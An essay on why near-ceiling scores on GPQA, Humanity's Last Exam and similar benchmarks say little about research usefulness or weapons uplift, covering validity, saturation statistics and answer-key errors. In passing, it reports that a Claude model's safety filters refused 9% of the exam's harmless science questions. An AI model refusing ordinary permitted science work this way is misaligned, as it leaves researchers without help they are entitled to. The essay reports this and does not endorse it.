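# Why saturated expert-question benchmarks say little about research usefulness or weapons uplift

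## What expert question sets are and how their scores are read

An expert question set is a benchmark, or standard test, for AI models. Specialists write the questions, and each has a fixed answer that a computer can mark. Three well-known sets are GPQA, a collection of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry; Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics to classics; and the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that come up in virology laboratories. The models tested are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. By September 2026 the best of them scored about 95% on the hardest part of GPQA, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a result in which a leading model scored about twice as high on the virology test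 as virologists who answered questions in their own specialities.

People take scores like these as a hopeful sign that the model can do science and an alarming sign that it could help someone make a weapon. Both conclusions go well beyond the exam results.

### How specialists make a question set and computers mark it

The organisers of an expert question set recruit specialists to write questions, give the answers and explain why they are right. Other specialists check the results, and the organisers discard questions that are too easy. For Humanity's Last Exam, they discarded questions that existing models could already answer, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's consortium of contributors explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The remaining questions are closed-ended, meaning that each has one agreed answer, which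 the marker has in advance in an answer key.

"Humanity's Last Exam" includes a published example about hummingbirds, which have a pair of small oval bones, each set in a flat sheet of tendon attached to a tail muscle. The required answer is the number of paired tendons this bone supports. Very few people know that number, but once an anatomist has written it down, anyone can mark the question without examining a hummingbird.

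Multiple-choice questions are even simpler to mark. In the version of GPQA that comes with Inspect Evals, an open collection of test software, the model is instructed to reply with a single letter from A to D. A program compares the letter with the key, and the score is the share of questions answered correctly. Random guessing among four options gives an average score of 25%. Most sets give no credit for "I don't know", as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out, so guessing can't lower a model's score.

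Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual design of these tests as text only, easy to grade, and solvable by a human expert in a few hours. It calls this design obsolete because the best models have now mastered so many of the tests that follow it.

### Baselines, ceilings and saturation

A score of 80% is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people under stated conditions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that on GPQA, experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field averaged 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with more than half an hour per question and free use of the web. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, asks developers to state how many people took part,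 what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. Without those details, readers can't tell which experts a model outperformed or under what conditions.

The ceiling is the highest score that someone who makes no mistakes could get, given that some questions have wrong or ambiguous official answers. If the answer key is wrong on five questions in a hundred, a scientist who answers every question correctly would lose about five marks, so the ceiling would be near 95%.

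Saturation is the state in which the best models score so close to the ceiling that the test no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this into a number. They take the gap between the best and the fifth-best model and divide it by the gap's standard error, roughly the difference that chance alone would produce on a test of limited size. Call the result R. Their saturation index is

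S = exp(−R²).

If the gap is half its standard error, S is about 0.78, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation. If the gap is twice its standard error, S falls to about 0.02. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more. The ranking of the benchmarks is more robust than that count. When they changed how heavily the formula weighs the size of a test, the order barely changed, but fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band.

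Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which models' scores bunch together far below the ceiling. A new kind of model may spread stagnant scores out again. They also distinguish saturation from reaching human level, because a test can still separate models after all of them have passed the human baseline. If a test was valid, a saturated score means that models can do the task it tested, but not necessarily a different one.

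### The two readings and their premises

Companies take that step in public. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, cites OpenAI's claim of "human-level performance" on graduate exams and Anthropic's of "graduate-level reasoning". Lawmakers take it too. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, benchmarks are among the indicators used to decide whether a model poses a systemic risk.

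Both the hopeful and the alarming readings treat the score as a proxy for a criterion, the real outcome that people want to predict. That outcome is completed research in the hopeful reading and an attack carried out in the alarming one. Inferring the criterion from the score requires three premises, which people who cite the scores seldom state.

1. *Sampling.* The questions draw on the skills that the job needs.
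2. *Bottleneck.* Those skills are what holds people back, so that a supply of them would lead to more research or more attacks.
3. *Elicitation.* The user can draw the skills out of the model.

The bottleneck premise can be false even when the sampling premise is true. A biologist may know every fact in the exam and still wait months for samples or money. Much of biology also happens in a wet lab, where people handle cells, liquids and other physical materials. This work relies on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and which people usually pick up by practice or from colleagues. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats missing tacit knowledge and bench skill as significant barriers for non-experts, but it also cites an analysis that calls such barriers overstated. This disagreement is about the bottleneck premise, and exam scores can't settle it.

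Elicitation means getting a model to do the best work it can. An examiner does much of this by posing a clear question that contains all the relevant facts, but a user has to know what to ask and notice when the reply is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people performed with its help. Safeguards can also keep a malicious user from getting information the model has. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that its Beam model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests.

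Researchers can test all three premises together by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. Uplift may depend on who the participants are. Weapons-related trials often recruit novices, who have little or no experience of laboratory biology. An expert in a neighbouring field would start with different knowledge and might benefit differently.

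The premises also matter to different degrees depending on how the score is used. Ruling out means using a low score to show that a danger is absent. This works if any model able to give dangerous help would also pass the exam, and if the testers got the tested model to do its best. Ruling in means using a high score to show that the danger is present. This requires that a model which passes the exam can also give dangerous help. Because the requirements differ, a test may be good for ruling a danger out but poor for ruling it in, or the reverse.

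### Which parts of the work a question can reach

Whether the sampling premise holds depends on what the work involves. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says the distinctive danger of automated research systems comes from combining knowledge, planning, procurement and physical execution in one system. Legitimate research has broadly the same parts, plus a few that exams leave out because no one knows the answer yet.

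| Part of the work | In research | In an attack | What a closed-ended question can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an aim | Finding an open problem worth the effort | Forming an intention | Nothing: the examiner supplies the problem |
| Knowledge | Knowing what others have found | Knowing the relevant science | Most of it |
| Planning | Designing a study and revising it as results come in | Organising a project | Single decisions, one at a time |
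| Procurement | Getting money, equipment and samples | Getting materials and equipment | Facts about it, not the doing |
| Physical work | Carrying out experiments | Carrying out practical work | Descriptions of it |
| Fault-finding | Working out why an experiment failed | Working out why an attempt failed | Failures that somebody has already explained |
| Judging the result | Deciding whether a finding is true and new | Knowing whether the attempt worked | Cases with a settled answer |

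The balance shifts from field to field. A mathematician needs no samples and no bench, so two of the rows nearly drop out.

### Construct validity, and what driving tests predict

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did, because they wanted to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Criterion evidence shows whether those who score higher also do better at the outcome the score stands in for. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) also distinguishes content validity, which concerns whether a test covers a whole ability or only the part that is easy to measure. The sampling premise is largely a matter of content validity, but the other two premises need criterion evidence, however good the questions are.

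The written driving test is a familiar case. A learner who passes it probably knows the traffic rules, but the criterion is safe driving. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, reports that theory tests appear to have no effect on crash risk. A meta-analysis of ten mostly older studies found no effect, and after the United Kingdom introduced its theory test in 1997, novices' attitudes and behaviour improved somewhat but their crash risk did not fall. An older literature review by VTRC, Virginia's transportation research council, found that written exams are poor at predicting which drivers will be unsafe, so an examiner would have to fail many safe drivers to stop one unsafe one.

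Hazard perception tests, which show candidates moving images of traffic, have better evidence behind them. Crash risk among novice drivers fell slightly after Britain introduced such a test, and Australian researchers found that crash involvement was 25% lower among candidates who passed one than among those who did not. Neither kind of test puts the candidate on a road, but hazard perception tests come closer to the task of driving.

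Criterion evidence, which shows whether scores predict real outcomes, is also hard to get. People who fail a driving test are not allowed to drive alone, so researchers cannot compare their crashes with those of people who pass. A test that nearly everyone passes also cannot separate safe drivers from unsafe ones. The US National Academies cite figures in which 97% of teenagers pass their driving test within two attempts, and about a third of newly licensed teenagers crash in their first year. Question sets near saturation have the same weakness. Criterion evidence is even harder to get for weapons, because researchers cannot stage an attack to see who succeeds. They have to use harmless tasks instead, which are also proxies, though closer ones than question sets.

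A test's validity depends on what is inferred from its scores. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to GPQA by examining whether its scores support increasingly broad claims. The scores show fairly directly that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in three sciences, provided the questions cover those sciences well. The claim that it can answer specialised scientific questions in general needs evidence that GPQA scores predict results on other tests. The claim that it has a general reasoning ability that carries over to new fields needs much more evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues found no evidence of predictive validity for GPQA, but they looked only at the evidence in the original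 GPQA paper, and later studies could supply it.

### What benchmark makers check

Benchmarks labelled "knowledge" and "reasoning" may not measure different abilities. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared two statistical models of the right and wrong answers, one with a single underlying ability and one with a separate ability for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, using separate abilities improved predictions by 0.011 when a knowledge test was paired with a reasoning test, and by 0.016 when both were reasoning tests. By this measure, a reasoning test differs from a knowledge test no more than it differs from another reasoning test. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not rule out one general ability behind all the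 scores. The study also compares benchmarks only with each other, so it provides no criterion evidence.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked how often benchmark makers examine validity. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose 445 of them for full review. For each, the reviewers recorded what the benchmark's makers wanted to measure, what task they set, how they scored it and what they claimed based on the scores.

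Most makers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. For scoring, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching against an answer key, and only 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Only about half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity. Just under a third compared results with a human baseline, and a similar share compared them with a more realistic setting. Bean and colleagues found at least one weakness in nearly every article. Their eight recommendations include defining the ability precisely, sampling questions to represent the whole task, checking whether the questions have leaked into training data, and explicitly justifying the link between the test and its real-world use.

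A missing check does not prove that a test fails, and some of the judgements were hard to make. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The choice of conferences matters more here, because GPQA appeared at a conference outside the six and Humanity's Last Exam appeared in the journal *Nature*. The percentages therefore describe the field's habits and don't measure the quality of either set.

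## GPQA: graduate science questions at their ceiling

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues released it in November 2023. "Google-proof" means a capable person outside the field cannot answer the questions by searching the web. Companies and independent testers usually report scores on a 198-question subset called GPQA Diamond.

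In one question, which Vals AI prints in full, two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the candidate must choose an energy difference large enough to tell them apart. A short-lived state's energy is spread over a range roughly equal to the reduced Planck constant divided by the state's lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, that range is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts. Only one of the four options, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger. A physicist who remembers the principle needs a minute or two, while an outsider may not know what to search for.

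In another question, a chemist leaving the laboratory complains that "my compounds are on top of each other". The correct answer is that the compounds have similar polarities. Chemists often separate mixtures by chromatography, in which compounds of similar polarity travel about the same distance and stay mixed. A model can learn this slang from text, but understanding the complaint is much easier than separating the compounds.

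### How the experts and non-experts did

Two specialists in the field and three skilled people from other fields tried to answer each question. Their answers produced the baselines of 65% for specialists and 34% for non-specialists. LabIndex, an online catalogue of benchmarks, also gives a specialist score of 74%, which excludes mistakes that were clear in retrospect. A question normally qualified for the Diamond set if both specialists answered it correctly and at most one of the three non-specialists did.

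That rule makes the human scores on Diamond hard to interpret. The three non-specialists could not average more than 33% on it, because the organisers dropped any question that two of them got right. The specialists' score rose for the same reason. LabIndex puts it at 81.3% on Diamond. (Since that is below 100%, the organisers must have let in some questions that a specialist missed.)

OpenAI later recruited experts with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions, and they scored just under 70%, according to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Their score is the fairest of the three because they had no part in selecting the questions. However, OpenAI did not state in its announcement how many experts took part or how long they had, both of which should be reported under the STREAM reporting standard.

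A model that scored 75% on Diamond was therefore above human experts by two of these baselines and below them by the third. People usually quote the 65% figure. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, prints that figure next to the Diamond scores on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* leaderboard, although it comes from the wider set.

### From a tool for supervising AI to a "PhD-level" badge

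Rein and colleagues built GPQA for research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI models that know more than their supervisors. They hoped such research would help experts "reliably get truthful information" from systems more capable than people, as quoted in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024).

In an experiment of this kind, a non-expert has to decide whether to believe a model's answer to a question they can't answer alone. The model might set out its reasoning, or a second model might argue for a different option. The experimenter has the answer key and can count how often each method leads the non-expert to the right answer. This is why the questions must have answers that specialists can settle and non-specialists can't look up. The experiment measures how much a method of supervision helps, so an experimenter would keep the model fixed and change the method.

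*FindTheFlaws* (2025) prepared 191 of the Diamond questions for this use. Specialists checked a correct step-by-step solution to each question. They also worked on flawed solutions, trying to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert.

Companies were more interested in the model's own score. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) states in its first paragraph that o1 exceeds "human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. It later adds that the result shows only that o1 is "more proficient in solving some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve". This caveat is accurate, but most readers would take "PhD-level" to mean much more.

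The announcement also reports that, on a single attempt at each question, o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry, for 77.3% overall. Its biology and chemistry scores were no higher than the average of OpenAI's own experts across all three subjects, so most of its lead came from physics. It may still have outscored the chemists on the chemistry questions, because OpenAI gave no human scores by subject.

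People soon applied the label to the questions as well. Epoch AI's *Introducing benchmarks dashboard* describes them as "PhD-level multiple choice questions". But students earn a doctorate by completing original research, and GPQA is closer to the exams they take before starting that research.

From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* argues that GPQA tests highly specific expertise, since the organisers chose questions that clever generalists fail, and that companies are wrong to present it as a test of reasoning. GPQA does test such expertise, but the scores suggest that reasoning matters too. Vals AI tested several models with extended reasoning switched on and off. Grok 4 Fast rose from 62% to 85% with reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 80% to 86%. Switching on reasoning adds no facts to a model, so these gains must come from better use of the facts it has. One version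 of Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception, scoring 77% with reasoning and 82% without it.

### From 39% to 96% in three years

In the original GPQA paper, GPT-4 scored 39%, the highest of the models tested. The later scores in the table come from independent testers.

| Date of model or test | Model | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% | GPQA's makers |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 50% | Vals AI |
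| Late 2024 | o1 | 73% | Vals AI |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 86% | Vals AI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 92% | Vals AI |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95% | Vals AI |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96% | Artificial Analysis |

Vals AI has since archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models.

Epoch AI compared the published GPQA scores of eight leading models, one per developer, with its own runs and found no statistically significant differences. But the comparison could detect only large exaggerations, because Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3 points. A developer could have overstated a score by 4 points or more without being detected.

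Test settings can make a bigger difference than that. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in how the two organisations ran the test, but it could not find the exact cause because testers often don't publish their prompts and settings.

### Faulty questions and the height of the ceiling

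Several groups have tried to work out how many Diamond questions have a wrong or doubtful official answer. *FindTheFlaws* made the most direct check, using 20 expert validators, 17 of them with doctorates in a relevant field. Their disagreements with the question writers led the project to mark seven of the 198 questions as unreliable. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original validators had already expressed doubt.

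*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for suspicious questions using only statistical patterns in models' answers, and flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it covered. On these questions, weak models tend to guess at random, while strong models agree on an option that the key marks as wrong. The key could be wrong, or the question writer could have set a good trap, as intended. No expert has adjudicated the six, and the audit treats GPQA's key as correct. One flagged question asks for the most common sources of hard-to-spot errors in genomics, which seems like something experienced people could reasonably disagree about.

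Epoch AI's estimate is higher. According to LabIndex, Epoch thinks about 8% of the questions (about 16) may be invalid.

If seven answers in the key are wrong, someone who makes no mistakes would get 191 questions right, or 96.5%. If 16 are wrong, that ceiling drops to 92%. LabIndex reports Epoch's own estimate of the ceiling as about 95%. GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% is just below the first ceiling and above the other two.

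A model could score above an estimated ceiling for a few reasons. The estimate may be too low. On ambiguous questions, the model may pick the official answer by luck or by inferring what the writer meant. It may also have seen the answers in its training data, since GPQA has been public for three years.

*VeRA* (2026) offers some evidence against simple memorisation. It turned the 198 questions into 871 variants and tested 16 models on both sets. The models averaged 79.3% on the originals and 79.4% on the variants. If they had memorised the original wording, they should have done worse on the variants. But language models, rather than people or a calculation, checked the answers to the variants, so *VeRA* does not use the result as a test of familiarity. The best of the 16 models also scored only 87% on the originals, so the study is not evidence about how later models reached 96%.

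### Why a gap of four questions is not a ranking

Even with a perfect answer key, 198 questions are too few to rank the best models. Think of them as a sample from all the questions that specialists might have written. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 95% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/198) = 0.0155, or about 1.5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 3 points either way.

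A model that scores 94.3%, an earlier LabIndex figure for the leading models, is two points, or four questions, behind GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Both models answered the same questions, so the fairest comparison looks only at those that one got right and the other got wrong. In the case most favourable to the higher scorer, it got four questions right that the other missed, and the reverse never happened. If the models were equally good, each of the four would be a coin toss, and four tosses all land the same way one time in eight. Researchers usually call a difference real only if chance would produce it less than one time in twenty. Here that would take at least six such questions, all favouring the same model, which is a gap of 3 points.

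Running the test many times, as Epoch does, averages out random variation in a model's answers, but not the effect of chance on which 198 questions the test contains.

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks and found that age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older tests and tests with fewer questions were more likely to be saturated. Two popular remedies, using open-ended answers and keeping the questions private, made no reliable difference, though only eight of the 60 tests were private. Tests written by experts did seem to last longer than others of a similar age. GPQA was written by experts, but it has few questions.

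Akhtar and colleagues list five top GPQA Diamond scores from 2025, ranging from 82.9% to 87.7%. With these scores and Diamond's 198 questions, the formula for their saturation index, S, gives 0.88, which is high saturation. The five best scores on Vals AI's leaderboard in September 2026, from 93.94% to 95.45%, give 0.97.

However, the formula penalizes small tests. It uses the square root of the number of questions to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, so a 198-question test counts as if it had 14. With the full 198, S is only 0.16 for the 2025 scores and 0.64 for the September 2026 scores. By this stricter calculation, it was too early to call GPQA saturated in 2025. LabIndex quotes an earlier judgment by Epoch AI that the test had "a bit more juice left", but by May 2026 Epoch AI was calling it "clearly saturated".

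### Range restriction, or how a good predictor stops predicting

Narrow score ranges cause a second problem, which would remain even if every score were exact. Suppose that across all models, GPQA scores have a correlation of 0.8 with usefulness in research, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. (The 0.8 is invented for the example.) Someone choosing a model today compares only the best ones, whose scores are nearly the same. Statisticians call this range restriction. If *r* is the correlation across all models, and *u* is the spread of scores in the narrow group divided by the spread in the full group, the correlation within the narrow group is

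r′ = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.1, this gives 0.08/√0.3664, or about 0.13. A strong predictor has become almost useless.

Usefulness has a part that correlates with the GPQA score and a part that doesn't. Across all models, the first part has a spread of 0.8 and the second has a spread of 0.6. Among the top models, the spread of the first part shrinks to a tenth of its size, 0.08, because the scores hardly differ, while the spread of the second stays at 0.6. Nearly all the remaining differences in usefulness therefore come from things that GPQA doesn't measure.

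A value of 0.1 for *u* is, if anything, too high. On Vals AI's leaderboard, the scores of all 138 models range from 27% to 95%, with a standard deviation of about 17 points. Among the top twenty, the standard deviation is only about 1 point, so *u* is about 0.065 and the correlation falls to about 0.09.

The formula assumes that the relationship is linear, with the same scatter at every score, and this may not hold near a ceiling. Range restriction affects only comparisons among models that all score near the top, so a model that scores 50% on GPQA is still probably worse at science than one that scores 95%.

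### What GPQA tracked while scores were far apart

The best defence of GPQA is that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on many others. GPQA scores were therefore a fair guide to general ability when they still varied widely between models.

Ren and colleagues measured this in 2024. They collected the scores of 26 chat models, from very small ones to the larger open models of the time, on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, common sense and reasoning. They then combined each model's 12 scores into one weighted total, choosing the weights to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. This total, the first principal component, accounted for about 71% of the variation. GPQA was not one of the 12 benchmarks, but its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the total. For comparison, the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the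 ACT, two American college admission tests, is about 0.82.

Composite indices also depend on benchmark scores rising and falling together. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single figure for each model, and LabIndex lists GPQA among its components. Such an index can still use GPQA to place older and weaker models, and harder tests to separate the leaders.

So GPQA measured more than exam technique. Scores rose from 39% to 96% during a period of real progress, and by 2026 AI systems were also solving open problems in mathematics. But in Ren and colleagues' work, "general ability" means performance on 12 other benchmarks, none of which was a research project. Their study shows that GPQA predicted other test scores, but not how well it predicted research. The improvement in both GPQA scores and research ability over the same three years is weak evidence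 of a link, because almost everything about AI models improved in those years.

Ren and colleagues worried instead about "safetywashing", their term for presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety, and they counted GPQA among the benchmarks open to it. Because GPQA came out of oversight research, a company could report a higher score as a safety result when it had only trained a bigger model. An oversight researcher could reply that nobody should use GPQA that way, since a proper experiment holds the model fixed. Ren and colleagues answer that such norms are weak and that people soon ignore them. The history of GPQA supports their answer, although companies ended up advertising scientific ability rather than safety.

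### One score, two readings

Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Models with more general ability answered more of the questions correctly, and the relationship was at least as strong as it was for GPQA. The reported correlations are negative, between −0.81 and −0.88, because the researchers reversed the scoring so that a model that knew less counted as safer.

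People can read a high GPQA score as a hopeful sign about research or an alarming sign about weapons, and both readings are based on a real correlation. If one general ability lies behind most test scores, a model that scores high on GPQA probably also knows a lot that is useful for research and for weapons.

Suppose GPQA scores have a correlation of 0.8 with usefulness in research and also 0.8 with usefulness to an attacker, with both kinds of usefulness measured on the same standard scale. The scores then have zero correlation with the difference between the two, so they can't be used to predict whether a model would help a scientist more than an attacker. That would require a measurement that correlates more strongly with one kind of usefulness than the other.

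Ren and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the hazard scores than the data support. They conclude that the potential for weaponisation "increases significantly" as models become more capable, but they measured only the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. Their conclusion also depends on the bottleneck and elicitation premises, which they did not test. They judge question scores much more strictly when companies treat them as evidence of safety than when the scores suggest danger.

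Developers can also make a model less dangerous with little change to its GPQA score. One way is unlearning, which could remove hazardous biology from a trained model and leave the rest of its science intact. One purpose of WMDP is to check whether unlearning has worked. Another way is to add safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests but still let it answer questions about quantum states.

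## Humanity's Last Exam: hard questions and doubtful answers

By the start of 2025 the best models scored above 90% on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, created Humanity's Last Exam to be an equally broad test that would stay difficult for longer. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, says it was designed to be "the last academic exam of its kind for AI".

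Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, biology and medicine 11%, and chemistry 7%. The rest covers physics, computing, engineering, the humanities and other subjects. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the others require a short exact answer such as a number.

A program can't mark short answers by comparing characters, because 0.5 and 1/2 may both be right. The organisers therefore used another language model, o3-mini, as the marker. They instructed it to check only whether a response matched the key, and not to argue for any other answer, so when the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly will lose the mark.

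### Prizes for questions that models fail

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

Before submitting a question, a writer had to try it on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the organisers allowed one model to be right, in case it had guessed. If a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning, they encouraged the writer to change the question, for instance by altering the number of options. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

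Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the questions in their own fields. Each question received one to three reviews, mostly to help the writer make it clearer and more precise. This left about 6,000 candidates, from which organisers and reviewers chose the final questions in a second round. Scale AI says the first release had 3,000 questions, which later corrections and removals reduced to 2,500. The organisers also keep a private set to check whether a model has merely memorised the public questions.

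The organisers removed some questions because a simple web search could answer them. They looked for questions that a model got right with web search and wrong without it, then inspected each one by hand. This makes sense in a test of what models know or can work out, but in research a fact is just as useful when it is easy to look up.

### No open-ended questions and no weapons

The organisers banned contributors from submitting open-ended questions or "content related to weapons of mass destruction", and both rules matter a great deal for how people should interpret the scores.

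The first ban makes automatic marking possible, but it also excludes the parts of research that have no settled answer. Some questions draw on contributors' own unpublished work, but even then the contributor already knows the answer and the model only has to reach it.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* acknowledges that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". The organisers hope the exam will speed up the move to more open-ended tests. Their claim that high accuracy would also demonstrate "cutting-edge scientific knowledge" is more doubtful, because their guidelines also allow questions about trivia and local customs. One published question requires translating a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone, a scholarly skill that few laboratories need.

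The second ban undermines the alarming reading. Because the exam deliberately excludes weapons questions, it doesn't sample what a model knows about weapons and can't measure it directly. A high score may still be indirect evidence of that knowledge, as it is with GPQA, but a high score on a hard exam in almost any subject would be too.

The total score also doesn't show which subjects a model is good at. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up 18% of the exam, so a model could gain 20 points from mathematics alone without getting better at biology. Someone worried about biological weapons would need at least the separate biology results, or a test of how much a model helps people, such as a later trial in which novices worked on some of the exam's questions.

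Companies' safeguards don't follow the exam's definition of dangerous content. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has filters for potentially harmful requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and a flagged request can go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of tasks across all its tests, mostly on science questions from sets such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions. The filters were evidently either reacting to topics that harmless science shares with dangerous work or being cautious, so a refusal doesn't show that the question would help anyone build a weapon.

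### How a filter for hard questions collects wrong answers

A filter that rejects every question models can answer also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys. A correct answer to such a question is marked wrong, so the question looks extremely hard, and the filter can't distinguish it from one that is actually hard.

Suppose that 5% of the questions people submit have a wrong key, and that models "fail" all of these. Suppose they also fail 20% of the sound questions. (Both percentages are invented for the example.) Out of 1,000 submissions, all 50 with wrong keys pass the filter, along with 190 of the 950 sound ones. The share of wrong keys among the questions that pass is then

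0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.05/0.24, or about 21%.

The share of questions with wrong answer keys has risen from one in twenty to one in five before any reviewer has seen them. With better models that fail only 10% of the sound questions, the share rises to 34%. A harder exam built the same way, with stronger models as the filter, is therefore likely to start with a larger share of bad questions.

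The real filter was about as strict as the one in the example, with roughly 19% of logged attempts leading to a submission, compared with 24%. The comparison is loose because writers could reword a question and try again. A reworded question may stump models because it is harder or because it has become ambiguous, and the filter accepts both. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents to search scientific literature, blamed the incentive to stump models for many of the bad questions it found.

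In the example, reviewers would have to find 40 of the 50 wrong keys, without throwing out any sound questions, just to get back to the original 5%. But the organisers told reviewers to focus on whether a question met the guidelines, and did not expect them to verify every solution in full. According to FutureHouse, reviewers could skip a full check if it would take more than five minutes.

A careful reviewer can catch unclear wording, a missing condition, a unit error or an answer that contradicts the standard literature. An answer based on the contributor's own unpublished experiment is much harder to check, and sometimes the reviewer would have to repeat the experiment to do so.

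Even if review corrected every answer, the exam would still consist of questions that a handful of models failed in 2024. This filter is a good way to find hard questions, but it doesn't produce a representative sample of what scientists need to know.

### What three audits counted as errors

FutureHouse noticed problems when it ran its literature agents on the exam's biology and chemistry questions, and in 2025 it audited the ones without images. The audit combined human review and AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse estimated that 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the questions had answers that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted. It then released a smaller set of questions that had passed both human and AI checks.

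One question that no model could answer asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may be too reactive to count as noble, and doesn't appear in published estimates of Earth's noble gases.

The Decoder's headline slightly overstates the audit's finding, because a published paper that contradicts an answer may itself be mistaken. The organisers used a different standard in their own checks. Before release, they had students from leading American universities solve two samples of 200 questions in full. Whenever a student disagreed with the key, the organisers, the question's author and the auditor discussed the question until they agreed. After the second round, the organisers estimated that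 experts would disagree with the answers to 15.4% of the public set. A sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way.

In response to FutureHouse, the organisers carried out another review of biology, chemistry and health questions, using several reviewers and giving authors a chance to reply. They found a disagreement rate of about 18%, which rose to 25% when they counted a question as faulty if even one expert dissented. FutureHouse's range is about 25% to 33%, so the two sides nearly agree when they apply a similar rule, and most of the dispute is about what should count as an error.

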